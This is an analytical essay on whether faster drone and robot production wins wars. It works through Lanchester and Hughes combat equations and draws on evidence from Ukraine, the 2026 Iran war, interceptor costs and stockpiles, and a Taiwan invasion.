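If robots began to build robots, China would start out installing them about nine times as fast as the United States. That ratio would not change if both countries' rates grew equally fast. If AI let the United States double its rate every year while China's doubled every two years, the United States would need more than six years to catch up, and it would have to keep its advantage in AI that whole time.

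## When does the side that builds faster win the war?

How much a side gains by building drones faster depends on what the drones attack, whether they survive the attack and how many the enemy can stop. Analysts have simple equations for each of these cases. Depending on the case, a side that builds twice as fast as its enemy either destroys the enemy's forces in about a year or gains very little.

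### Lanchester's square law

The best-known equations come from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who worked them out during World War I and intended them for air combat. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. Let *A* and *B* stand for the number of machines that two countries have. Each of A's machines destroys *a* of B's machines a day, and each of B's destroys *b* of A's. The two forces then change at these rates:

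- d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*
- d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

If B has 500 machines and each destroys 0.02 a day, for example, A loses 10 a day.

Multiplying the first equation by *aA* and the second by *bB* makes both right-hand sides −*abAB*, so *aA* × d*A*/d*t* always equals *bB* × d*B*/d*t*. Since *A* × d*A*/d*t* is half the rate at which *A*² changes, *aA*² and *bB*² fall at the same rate. The difference *aA*² − *bB*² therefore stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, B runs out of machines first and A wins.

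A side's fighting strength is thus the effectiveness of each machine times the square of the number of machines. The number is squared because doubling a force doubles the damage it does and halves the share of the force that each loss removes. If 1,000 machines fight 500 of the same quality, the larger force destroys all 500 and loses only 134. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) gives the general formula, in which A, if it wins, has √(*A*² − (*b*/*a*)*B*²) machines left.

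The square law applies when both sides know where their opponents are and can move to a new target after each kill, according to the Dupuy Institute (2018), which studies historical combat. If they know only the enemy's general location, they have to fire into an area, and they hit more when it contains more targets. Lanchester's linear law then applies, and fighting strength is effectiveness times numbers, not effectiveness times numbers squared.

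Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi (2021), in *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare*, prove both laws and point out a flaw in the square-law equations, which don't end the battle when one side has no forces left. If the calculation continues past that point, the beaten army's size becomes negative and the winner's starts to grow, so analysts have to stop it themselves.

### RAND's comparison of quantity and quality

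*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines whether AI will favour large numbers of cheap weapons or small numbers of expensive ones. It also covers hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. Burdette and colleagues wrote the study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and call it a preliminary assessment.

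In 1945, for example, Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller plane, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. Under the square law, three Mustangs for each Me 262 would have cancelled this advantage, because 3² = 9.

A modern version has 300 autonomous fighters facing 950 cheaper ones, with each of the better fighters again killing nine times as fast. The fighting strengths are 9 × 300² = 810,000 and 950² = 902,500, so the cheaper force wins with about 304 aircraft left. The better fighters destroy about two aircraft for each one they lose. ScienceBlog describes them as killing nine enemies for every loss, which cannot be right, because at that ratio 300 fighters would easily destroy 950 opponents.

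A large force of robotic aircraft may also cost less in total than a smaller crewed force. Burdette and colleagues estimate that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost about 21 percent as much as a crewed Chinese J-20. A side that needed three robotic fighters for each J-20 would spend about 64 percent as much as its opponent. In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more. Robotic aircraft change this because they need no cockpit, life support or pilot training.

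Burdette and colleagues conclude that, for some uses, quantity "could gain a significant edge" over quality, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They still expect expensive weapons to keep important roles, and suggest that a country's advantage in quality over a sophisticated rival could reach about nine to one at most. An earlier RAND analysis, discussed in History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own*, gave American fighters a 27-to-1 advantage over Chinese ones, but greater numbers overcame it. Under Lanchester's square law, which makes a force's strength proportional to the square of its size, China would need 5.2 aircraft for each American one to offset that advantage.

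These results depend on the whole force fighting at once. If the 950 cheap fighters arrive in two waves of 475, the 300 better ones destroy both waves and have about 200 left. MacKay shows that splitting a force into *N* equal parts that fight one after another divides its strength by *N*.

The results also assume that both sides can aim at individual aircraft. If neither could, the linear law would apply and the 300 better fighters would win with about 194 left. The cheap side would need nine times as many aircraft to match them, instead of three. Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help militaries hide by coordinating decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements. If they are right, better hiding could reduce the advantage of cheap production.

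### Adding production

Lanchester's basic equations describe a single battle between forces that receive no reinforcements. In a long war, factories replace some of the losses. In 1951, RAND analysts Giamboni, Mengel and Dishington studied a related problem in *Simplified Model of a Symmetric Tactical Air War*, modifying the equations to describe how two air forces grow and shrink.

Suppose both countries' machines are equally good and each destroys *k* enemy machines a month. Country A builds p_A machines a month and Country B builds p_B. Then:

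- d*A*/d*t* = p_A − *kB*
- d*B*/d*t* = p_B − *kA*

Both countries start with 1 million machines, and *k* is 0.1, so it takes ten machines to destroy one enemy machine a month. A builds 200,000 a month and B builds 100,000.

| Month | A's machines (millions) | B's machines (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 1.64 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 2.03 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 2.51 | 0.19 |
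| 13.2 | 2.73 | 0 |

B loses its last machine after about 13 months, when A has about 2.7 million. By then A has lost 0.9 million machines and B has lost 2.3 million. At first B builds as many machines as it loses, and after three months its force is only 5 percent smaller. B's government could easily miss how badly the war was going if it watched only its own numbers.

A large enough stock at the start can make up for slower factories. Let *D* be A's lead, *A* − *B*. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

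d*D*/d*t* = (p_A − p_B) + *kD*

The right-hand side is zero when B is ahead by (p_A − p_B)/*k* machines, which here is 100,000/0.1, or 1 million. If B starts with 2 million machines and A with 1 million, A loses and builds 200,000 a month while B loses and builds 100,000, so the war could go on forever without either force changing size.

This balance is unstable. If B starts with 2.1 million machines, it destroys A's force in 30 months. If it starts with 1.9 million, A destroys B's force in 37 months. Better machines can also shift the balance. If each of B's machines destroyed 0.2 enemy machines a month, two forces of 1 million would stay level even though A builds faster.

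The stock that B needs also depends on how fast the two sides destroy each other's machines. B would need a lead of 200,000 with *k* at 0.5, but 2 million with *k* at 0.05. The slower the fighting, therefore, the more it favours the side with faster factories over the side that starts with more machines.

Rapid growth in output can make the lead a slower producer needs larger than it can build, which gives it one reason to fight early. In the earlier example of unequal growth, where A's output doubles every year and B's every two years, A builds 1 million more machines a month than B after four years. With *k* at 0.1, B would then need a lead of 10 million machines, more than it would have built in those four years.

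### Why one-way drones are different

In the production model, every machine keeps destroying enemy machines until the enemy destroys it. That is roughly right for an armed ground robot or a bomber drone that returns to base, but wrong for an FPV drone or a Geran, which can be used only once. These drones also mostly attack soldiers, vehicles and buildings, so they do little to reduce the enemy's stock of drones.

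In a long war, a country cannot launch one-way drones faster than it builds them. If A builds 200,000 a month, B builds 100,000 and a quarter of each side's drones hit their targets, A makes 50,000 hits a month and B makes 25,000. A does twice as much damage, but B can still launch another 100,000 drones the next month. A's lead grows as the production model describes only if A hits the factories, depots and crews that B needs to keep launching.

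### Hughes's salvo equations

Davis (2025) argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that drones resemble missiles more than bullets. Lanchester's equations describe a continuous stream of fire in which each shot does a little damage. Missiles arrive in salvos, each can do heavy damage, and defenders can shoot them down. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain and researcher, published equations for combat with missile salvos in 1995.

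Suppose each of A's ships fires *f* accurate missiles in a salvo, each of B's ships can intercept *d* missiles, and *s* hits put a ship out of action. One salvo from A then puts this many of B's ships out of action:

(*fA* − *dB*)/*s*

The answer cannot be below zero or above the number of ships B has. A matching equation gives A's losses.

Suppose ten ships fire four missiles each at ten ships that can each intercept three, and two hits disable a ship. Ten of the 40 missiles get through and disable five ships. With 12 attacking ships, 18 missiles get through and disable nine. With seven, the defenders stop all 28. Because the defenders can stop only a fixed number of missiles, a modest increase in the attacking force can greatly increase the damage.

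Hughes also found that a weaker fleet could defeat a stronger one by firing first. Suppose five ships face ten, and each ship can fire four missiles, intercept one, and sinks after one hit. If the ten fire first, they sink the five. If both fire at once, neither fleet survives. But if the five fire first, ten of their 20 missiles get through and sink all ten enemy ships, so finding the enemy first can matter more than having twice as many ships.

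The same subtraction applies to drone raids. Suppose a country's defences can stop 700 drones a night. An attacker that launches 800 gets 100 through, and one that launches 1,000 gets 300 through. A 25 percent increase in launches therefore triples the number that reach their targets.

Even a slow producer can get drones past defences that stop up to 700 a night if it saves them for large raids. A country that builds 200 a day, about the rate at which Russia builds Gerans, would get none through if it launched 200 every night. If it launched 1,000 every fifth night, 300 would get through each time, an average of 60 a night. With 2,000 every tenth night, the average would be 130. This may be one reason Russia alternates between small raids and very large ones. A country that built 400 a day could launch the same large raids twice as often and do twice the damage.

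Real defences miss some drones even in small raids, and they may stop fewer after several heavy nights because they are short of interceptors. The number that get through therefore probably rises more smoothly than in the example. Launch sites and crews also limit how many drones an attacker can send at once, however many it has saved.

### Do Lanchester's laws fit real battles?

Lanchester's laws fit historical battles poorly. In *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations*, Das reviews attempts to fit them to battles of World War II and the Korean War. Researchers who studied the 1943 tank battle at Kursk and the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 found that none of the classical laws fitted consistently. For the Inchon–Seoul campaign of 1950, the square law fitted poorly unless researchers divided the campaign into smaller engagements.

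MacKay does not find this surprising, because the equations describe constant, indiscriminate slaughter, and armies rarely collect accurate daily figures under those conditions. Where good records exist, the fighting was more likely a series of small engagements.

Some researchers have instead used battle data to estimate how much numbers matter. MacKay cites Dean Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, which implies that fighting strength grows with numbers to the power of 0.7, not 2. In that case, a force would need about 23 times as many machines to offset a ninefold disadvantage in effectiveness. Estimates vary so much from battle to battle that MacKay considers these models of little use for predicting a particular one. RAND's threefold figure is therefore close to the best case for the side with more machines and should not be treated as a general rule.

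The Dupuy Institute compared two collections of battles, one of them from World War II, and found that the ratio of forces was not a good predictor of success in either. But these battles understate the value of numbers, because outnumbered commanders often avoid fighting unless they have some other advantage, such as surprise or better ground. The evidence also comes from single battles and campaigns, while production has most of its effect over months and years.

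A side can lose far more machines and still win, as the Soviets did at Kursk. At Prokhorovka, they lost 414 tanks and the Germans lost 98, according to Das. Hitler then called off the offensive. The Soviets had brought in reserves during the battle and counter-attacked within days.

### What does the war in Ukraine show?

Ukraine and Russia build similar numbers of small drones, so their war provides little evidence about the effects of a large production gap. The war is more useful for judging which equations apply. If small drones fought like the reusable machines in the production model, even a slight lead would grow until one side had no drones left. Instead, both sides have expanded their drone forces while using up thousands of drones a day.

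Drones have mainly made movement dangerous. The Hoover Institution says massed assaults bring extraordinarily heavy losses. An army still needs to concentrate troops to take and hold an objective, but concentrated troops attract drones. Davis calls this the "mass effect". A tank has to come within about 2.5 kilometres of a drone operator to use its gun, and one operator flying one drone at a time can attack it six times before it gets that close.

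Davis concludes that Lanchester's and Hughes's equations apply in different places. Where both sides can find and hit each other, Hughes's equations apply, and troops should spread out. Once attackers have suppressed the enemy's drones and sensors, they can concentrate their forces in line with Lanchester's square law, but only briefly.

This is only partly convincing. Long-range raids arrive in salvos, but crews near the front launch FPV drones one after another all day, which looks more like continuous fire. The deadlock on the ground may have more to do with who can see whom. Drone crews work from trenches and buildings and can aim at attacking troops, who have to cross open ground and often know only roughly where the crews are.

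Das describes a version of Lanchester's equations for ambushes that fits this situation. The hidden side uses aimed fire, and the exposed side fires into an area. Let *X* be the number of attackers and *Y* the number of hidden crews. Each day, a crew destroys *b* attackers and an attacker destroys a fraction *c* of the remaining crews. The attackers win if ½*cX*² is greater than *bY*.

Suppose 100 crews each destroy one attacker a day, and each attacker destroys 0.01 percent of the crews a day. About 1,400 attackers would be an even match for the crews. If the attackers could see the crews and each could destroy one a day, 100 would be enough. Finding the crews may help an army trying to advance more than doubling its supply of drones would.

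An article in War on the Rocks suggests that drones may dominate in Ukraine because of how the two armies fight, much as some historians think cavalry dominated medieval battlefields because infantry had become so bad. If so, a better-trained army might break through without building more drones than its enemy. No one has tested this in a war with so many drones, and Russia and Ukraine have both had strong reasons to find a way through.

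### What limits the value of extra drones?

**Range.** Extra drones help only if they can reach the fighting. According to Davis, cheap small drones now regularly fly more than 30 kilometres. If an army spreads drones of that range evenly along a 1,000-kilometre front, only about 6 percent can reach any one point on it. The army can move more crews to that point, but the enemy may see them coming. In a war with China, American forces would probably fight mostly in the Pacific, far from the continental United States. *The US Military's $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China* (Brest, 2026) reports that this distance makes long-range weapons especially important.

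**Targeting.** Armies also have to find real targets. If the enemy sets out three convincing decoys for every vehicle, only a quarter of hits will land on real vehicles. A country that builds twice as many drones as its enemy would then destroy half as many vehicles, if the enemy's drones hit only real ones. Davis notes that a convincing decoy now needs the right heat and radio signals as well as the right shape, so it takes effort to make.

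Jamming can let the side that builds more slowly score more hits. Suppose A launches 200,000 drones a month, B launches 100,000, and half of each side's drones hit. If B's jammers cut A's hit rate to 20 percent, A scores 40,000 hits a month and B scores 50,000. This kind of advantage tends to be temporary. Davis reports that Russia and Ukraine have often adapted to each other's innovations in less than 12 weeks.

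**Logistics.** Faster production helps only if the machines reach the front. In the production example, an enemy that destroyed half of A's deliveries would cancel A's advantage, because each side would then receive 100,000 machines a month. *Optimization in a non-linear Lanchester-type model involving supply units* (2020) models a related problem in which each fighting force has a supply unit and destroys fewer enemies when it loses its supplies. The enemy therefore has to choose between attacking the force and attacking its supplies.

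An army also has to divide its resources between fighting and support. MacKay considers a force whose effectiveness rises in proportion to the number of support units per fighting unit. Such a force is strongest when half of its units are in support. A country that neglected trucks, batteries and repair teams to spend everything on drones would be weaker than its drone output suggests.

**Obsolescence.** Stored drones quickly become outdated, as the Pentagon's Travis Metz told Brest. If half of a stockpile becomes useless every three months, a country's useful stock can never exceed about 4.3 months of output, however long it saves. That is about 870,000 drones for a country that builds 200,000 a month, and 430,000 for one that builds 100,000. The slower producer in the earlier example could not build up the lead of 1 million drones it needed, because its whole stock would be smaller than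 that.

Burdette and colleagues, however, expect that air forces could store robotic aircraft for years, as they do missiles. The disagreement may arise because airframes and engines age more slowly than software and radios. A country that could replace only the outdated parts would keep much more of its stockpile useful.

### When does greater output win, and when does it lead to stalemate?

A defender can stop an invasion with fewer drones than the invader has, as long as it has enough to destroy the troops and vehicles the invader sends. If the defender builds 100,000 drones a month and one in ten destroys a vehicle, it can destroy 10,000 vehicles a month. If the invader can send only 5,000 a month, it gains little by doubling its own drone output, unless the extra drones protect the vehicles or destroy the defender's drone crews. When both sides have enough drones to stop an advance,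 a stalemate is likely, even if one side builds twice as many as the other.

A country below that level is in much more danger. The United States has received about 2,300 small drones a month through Drone Dominance. If one in ten destroyed a vehicle, the total would be 230 vehicles a month. American forces have many other weapons, but a smaller country with that output and little else could not stop a large invasion. The defender's security depends on how many weapons it can build in absolute terms, and a hundredfold gap is dangerous mainly because it often means that the slower side cannot build enough.

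The side that builds faster is also more likely to win when machines mostly fight other machines and survive to fight again. Small drones in Ukraine do not fit this description well, but armed ground robots and reusable aircraft might. If these take over more of the fighting, wars could come to resemble the production model, in which a side with twice the output destroys the other's force in about a year.

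Even then, destroying an enemy's machines may not achieve the aims of the war. The United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran between 28 February and 8 April 2026. Paul Scharre (2026) reports in *خسارة حرب المستقبل* ("Losing the War of the Future"), an essay published in Arabic translation by Arab48, that Iran still launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. The drone launches averaged about 110 a day, far fewer than Russia launches in its largest raids. Scharre judges that the United States did not achieve its aims, although it was much stronger by every measure. Iran still controlled the Strait of Hormuz when he wrote. America's advantage was mainly in aircraft and missiles, so this is indirect evidence about drone production, but it shows that a weaker country can keep fighting effectively under heavy bombardment.

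Taking and holding territory is harder still. Davis warns that an infantry company may succeed in an attack and then suffer a disastrous defeat, because it has to stay where the enemy's drones can find it. An invader with more drones can protect its troops better, but it has to keep doing so as long as the defender has drone crews within range.

In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) argues that swarms could make attacking easier again if commanders have a clear plan for using them. A swarm that could find hidden crews and attack many of them at once would remove much of the defender's advantage. In the ambush example, it could reduce the number of attackers needed from about 1,400 to about 100. A country that could build thousands of such swarms might then use its higher output to take territory. Today's swarms are small, and nobody has shown that they can clear the crews from even a short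 stretch of front.

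## Can defences cancel an advantage in numbers?

Cheap defences can cancel much of an attacker's advantage in numbers, but only against some weapons and in some places. By its own count, Ukraine now stops about nine in ten of Russia's slower long-range drones, often with interceptors that cost less than a tenth as much. It stops fewer of the jet-powered ones, and both Ukraine and the United States are short of interceptors for ballistic missiles.

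### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender deployed. If the ratio is 3, an attacker must spend $3 billion to beat a defence that cost $1 billion, so a country can stay safe from a neighbour with twice its output. If the ratio is 1, the same neighbour could conquer it.

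The balance between offence and defence depends on the attacker's objective, the form of conflict and the actors involved (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*). For example, drones could make it harder to capture a town but easier to burn down its power station.

Many scholars hold that when attacking is easy, states feel threatened and are more likely to arm or strike first. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* qualifies this view with a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defenders have a large advantage. They do worst when attackers have a moderate one, because they pay for large arsenals and still fight large wars. When attackers have a large advantage, wars are likely but shorter and cheaper.

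### What does it cost to stop one drone?

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount a defender spends to stop one weapon divided by the amount the attacker spent on it. An attacker with the same budget can hope to exhaust the defender if the ratio is above 1, but the defender gains from each exchange if it is below 1.

Estimates of a Shahed-type drone's price range from $20,000 to $80,000, and CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* uses $35,000. A Patriot missile costs more than $3 million and a Ukrainian Sting interceptor drone about $2,500, according to Just Security. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s 5th Assault Brigade Trades $2,000 Sting Drones For $50,000 Russian Shaheds* (2026) reports that the Sting's maker, Wild Hornets, claims a hit rate of 80 to 90 percent. At 80 percent, a defender needs an average of 1.25 Stings per kill. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* gives the prices of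 the two air-to-air missiles in the table below, and the table assumes that every missile hits.

| Interceptor | Cost per kill | Ratio against a $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $3,000,000 | 86 |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | $1,030,000 | 29 |
| Sidewinder air-to-air missile | $447,000 | 13 |
| Sting interceptor drone | $3,125 | 0.09 |

If only one Sting in ten hit, the ratio would still be about 0.7, so the result would hold even if the maker had greatly exaggerated the hit rate.

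The ratio of interceptor price to drone price leaves out the value of what the drone would have destroyed. A $1 million missile that saves a $20 million transformer is a good purchase, as long as the defender has more missiles. In Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses as Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors*, Tom Karako, who directs missile defence research at CSIS, said that the focus on price can obscure capacity, which is a more pressing constraint.

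Output figures support him. Lockheed Martin builds about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles a year, and Russia builds about 200 Gerans a day, so a year of missile production equals about three days of drone production. At the company's target of 2,000 missiles a year by 2030, it would equal about ten days. Wild Hornets, by contrast, claims to build more than 10,000 Stings a month, or over 300 a day.

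### How do defences stop drones?

**Anti-aircraft guns** fire rapidly at a drone, using radar to track it and a computer to aim. In 2018, Shmuel Shmuel argued that the computing power behind robotic vehicles would also make these guns a cheap defence against swarms. Paul Scharre agreed that guns work, but replied that an attacker could overwhelm them by building expendable drones. *Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own* (Dupuy Institute, 2018) describes the exchange. Each gun protects only a small area because its range is short, and CSIS notes that falling shells limit the use of guns over cities. Ukraine is adding modern gun systems such as Skynex and Skyranger, but its published totals do not show how many drones guns shoot down.

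**Jamming.** A jammer can disrupt satellite navigation as well as a pilot's radio link. It can affect many drones at once and uses no ammunition, but it does little against drones with fibre-optic cables or automated guidance. Defenders can still try to fool the guidance software. Kallenborn notes in *Swords and Shields* that stickers on a stop sign have misled a self-driving car, and that defenders can prepare the battlefield more easily than attackers can. Ukraine counts jammed drones together with those it shoots down, which also hides how well jamming works.

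Interceptor drones are small, fast drones that chase other drones. Two Ukrainian models, the Sting and the P1-Sun, use thermal cameras and AI-assisted targeting to follow targets at night, according to UNITED24 Media's *The Cheap Ukrainian Interceptor Drones the World Is Racing to Get* (2026). An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said P1-Suns shot down more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones in 2026 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026*, 2026).

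The main limit of interceptor drones is speed. A Sting first shot down a jet-powered Geran-3 in December 2025, but DroneXL (2026) warned in March that drones flying at 450 kilometres an hour could reverse Ukraine's cost advantage. Interceptor crews have since told the BBC that some Shaheds are too fast for them, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026). Ukraine therefore relies heavily on F-16s and other fighter aircraft against jet-powered drones, although new interceptor models have shot down dozens of them, as UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* reports. Assuming a jet-powered Geran costs $100,000, a Sidewinder missile used to shoot it down costs about 4.5 times as much, which gives the cost advantage back to the attacker.

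**Lasers and microwaves.** A laser heats one spot on a drone until something burns through or fails. Each shot costs little more than the electricity, but the beam has to stay on one drone at a time, and fog or smoke weakens it. A microwave weapon's wider beam can disrupt the electronics of several drones at once, but usually at short range, and shielding can protect against it. Both could in principle defeat large swarms cheaply. They seem to have contributed little so far, since Ukraine's General Staff names neither among the forces it credits for interceptions in October and November 2026.

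### How many drones get through?

Nearly all interception rates come from the defending government, which has reason to make its defences look good. Ukraine's General Staff supplied the figures in two UA.News reports, *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*, which covers a week in November. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) defence ministry supplied the figures in Breaking Defense (2026), which cover the first days of the war with Iran.

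| Dates in 2026 | Attacking drones | Share stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February to 8 March | Iranian drones over the UAE | 94% | UAE, in Breaking Defense |
| October | Conventional Shaheds | 89% | Ukraine, in UA.News |
| October | Jet-powered Shaheds | 66% | Ukraine, in UA.News |
| 22 to 28 November | Conventional Shaheds and decoys | 91% | Ukraine, in UA.News |
| 22 to 28 November | Jet-powered Shaheds | 77% | Ukraine, in UA.News |

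A small change in the share of drones stopped can make a large difference to the damage. In October, 11 percent of conventional Shaheds got through, compared with 34 percent of jet-powered ones. Russia could get as many drones through by switching a factory from slow drones to fast ones as by tripling its output of slow ones. Ukraine failed to stop 1,614 of the 6,473 drones Russia launched that month, and the two rates imply that about four-fifths of those 1,614 were jet-powered.

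Defenders can gain in the same way. If Ukraine could hold the interception rate it reached in late November, Russia would have to launch about 50 percent more jet-powered drones than in October to get the same number through. One good week is weak evidence that Ukraine could hold that rate, since fog, raid size and missile supply all affect the results.

Some sources claim higher interception rates. In UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026), a Ukrainian aviation expert put the rate for conventional drones at 95 to 99 percent, which is more than the General Staff claims for October or late November. Fainberg and Fadlon (2026), in *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, report that the UAE had intercepted 2,256 drones and 537 ballistic missiles by the ceasefire on 8 April, at rates above 95 percent, but warn that wartime censorship makes these rates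 hard to verify. The heaviest attacks were also brief. CSIS found that Iran fired more than 2,000 drones across the region in the first four days, but its drone launches had fallen by 83 percent after a week.

### How long do interceptor missiles last?

The war with Iran used up American interceptor missiles much faster than factories could replace them. According to KIRO 7's *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles*, CSIS estimates that the United States had 2,330 Patriot interceptors before the war and 1,030 at the April ceasefire. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that it had between 759 and 827 by late July, after more fighting. Stocks of THAAD, a longer-range interceptor, fell from 452 to between 234 and 278. THAAD stocks were already low because American forces had fired more than 150 at Iranian missiles during the Twelve-Day War of June 2025. Replacing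 those would take more than 18 months at the current production capacity of 96 a year.

THAAD stocks may be lower still. Unnamed officials told Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky that nearly four-fifths of the stock was gone (*US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors*, 2026). A week earlier, however, three people who had seen Pentagon data told Winkie and Cohen that the CSIS estimates were close to the government's own (*US weapons stockpiles continue to dwindle*, 2026). Park expects both stocks to take three years or more to recover (*Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*).

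Fainberg and Fadlon argue that Iran used cheap drones to use up its enemies' expensive interceptors. That may be true of the Gulf states, but CSIS found that American forces hardly ever fired Patriots at cheap drones. They used them mainly against ballistic missiles, which they have no other good way to intercept. The shortage of interceptors is therefore due more to slow missile production than to drones.

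The shortage of interceptors has affected decisions. Winkie and Cohen cite an NBC News report that American commanders were letting Iranian missiles fall on empty parts of their bases to save interceptors. According to Cohen and colleagues, advisers raised the shortage before President Trump called off strikes on Iran, although Gulf allies' fear of retaliation also influenced the decision. Ukraine faces a worse shortage. President Zelenskyy has asked to build Patriots under licence, but Defense One (2026) reported that this would produce no usable missiles until 2030.

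### What happens when both sides build more?

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the offence-defence balance can change because both sides build more, even if neither gets ahead. Most discussions treat the balance as fixed for a given technology.

Their model of a ground invasion shows how. Suppose an attacker can strike at any of ten places along a front. Neither side can usefully put more than 1,000 machines in one place, because the machines would get in each other's way. Defending is easier, so the attacker loses two machines for each one it destroys. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its machines evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own.

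| Machines on each side | Defenders at each place | Attackers that break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0 |

More machines help the attacker at first, because it can exploit thinly held places, but they help the defender once it has enough to hold every place strongly. A defender with 5,000 machines could then stop an attacker with 50,000, because only 1,000 of the attacker's machines could fight at each place. A slower producer would therefore need only enough machines to cover the front, not as many as its enemy.

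This result covers a single round of fighting. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, though they have not studied this in depth. More rounds could matter a lot when one side produces faster than the other. In each wave of the example, the attacker loses two machines for every defending machine, so an attacker that replaced its losses more than twice as fast as the defender could eventually wear the defence down.

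Missile defence works differently. Suppose an attacker fires *A* missiles and the defender divides *D* interceptors evenly among them. Each interceptor has a chance *P* of destroying its target, and each surviving missile has a chance *Q* of hitting. The expected number of hits is:

*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

If *P* is 0.75 and every surviving missile hits, 100 missiles against 100 interceptors produce 25 hits, and 200 against 200 produce 50. Equal growth on both sides helps the attacker because the same share of a larger salvo gets through. The defender fares much worse if only the attacker adds missiles. A defender with 200 interceptors lets through about six of 100 missiles, but 50 if the attacker doubles its salvo to 200.

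Garfinkel and Dafoe thought drone defence might be more like the ground invasion. Defensive drones could hover over a target, coordinate and destroy several attackers one after another, until they filled the airspace around it. They called this plausible but far from certain. Most of today's interceptor drones are lost in destroying a single target, which makes them more like the missiles in the formula. Reusable interceptors, guns and lasers are closer to the defence Garfinkel and Dafoe described.

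### The argument over a drone revolution

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the best-known sceptics about drones argued that air defences would contain them. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) studied the wars in Libya and Syria and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, which many commentators had treated as proof of a drone revolution. They concluded that air warfare remained a contest between hiding and finding, and that drones were vulnerable to jamming and air defences, needed expensive support and skilled crews, and did not remove the need for close combat.

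Their study covered only large drones that fly at medium altitude for many hours, most of them heavier than 600 kilograms, which excludes FPV drones and the Shahed. Since then, Russia and Ukraine have put millions of small drones into service, and an attack can now succeed even if most of them are lost. Ukraine has also used drones to make up for some of its shortage of soldiers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that drones do little to offset military weakness. But the study's emphasis on hiding, jamming and air defence has held up well.

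In the late 19th century, some French strategists expected cheap torpedo boats to make Britain's large warships too vulnerable to use. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* describes how navies responded with nets, quick-firing guns and destroyers, which were small and fast like the torpedo boats. Interceptor drones are a similar response to the Shahed because they copy its main advantage, a low price.

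### Land fronts, cities and the Taiwan Strait

People who think cheap drones favour defenders are usually thinking of the front line, where drones spot and destroy massed assaults. Kallenborn adds that defensive machines may be cheaper because they don't have to move and can be designed for a known battlefield. Better defences against drones could weaken the defender's advantage. Ukraine's General Staff says its forces shot down 7,225 of the 7,947 Lancet and Molniya attack drones that Russia launched near the front between 29 October and 4 November, or 91 percent, according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026). That count does not include FPV drones. An attacker that could do the same to a defender's drones might be able to cross open ground again, but it would have to bring its guns and interceptor crews forward with the troops, where the enemy could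 find them more easily.

Attacks on cities favour the attacker more, because power stations cannot move or hide and the attacker chooses when and where to strike. Suppose a country can stop 2,000 drones in a night, but has spread its defences evenly over ten regions. If an attacker sends 800 drones to one region, the defences there can stop 200, and 600 get through. Faster production therefore makes deterrence by punishment more credible. It helps much less with conquest, because the attacker still needs an army to take the city.

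To conquer Taiwan, China would have to send ships across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and ships in open water are easier to find than drone crews on land. Most small drones could not cross the strait on their own, so China's capacity to mass-produce them would matter less than its supply of ships and long-range weapons.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the 1944 Normandy landings to show how a sea crossing fits their invasion model. The Allies deceived Germany about where they would land, so German forces had to spread out. Congestion on the beaches limited how many troops the Allies could land at once. With much larger forces on both sides, Germany could have defended every likely beach. An island with few good landing places needs fewer weapons to defend them all. In the earlier example, defending four places instead of ten would take 2,000 machines instead of 5,000.

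China could also bombard Taiwan and the American bases that would support it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, forecasts that American missile stocks would run out within the first week of a war over Taiwan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles* (2026). Defense One points out that this forecast does not account for cheap Chinese drones, which could worsen the shortage. Taiwan might therefore sink a landing force but still be unable to protect its ports and power stations. If China also cut off shipping, Taiwan would have to fight with weapons it had stored or could build from parts already on the island.

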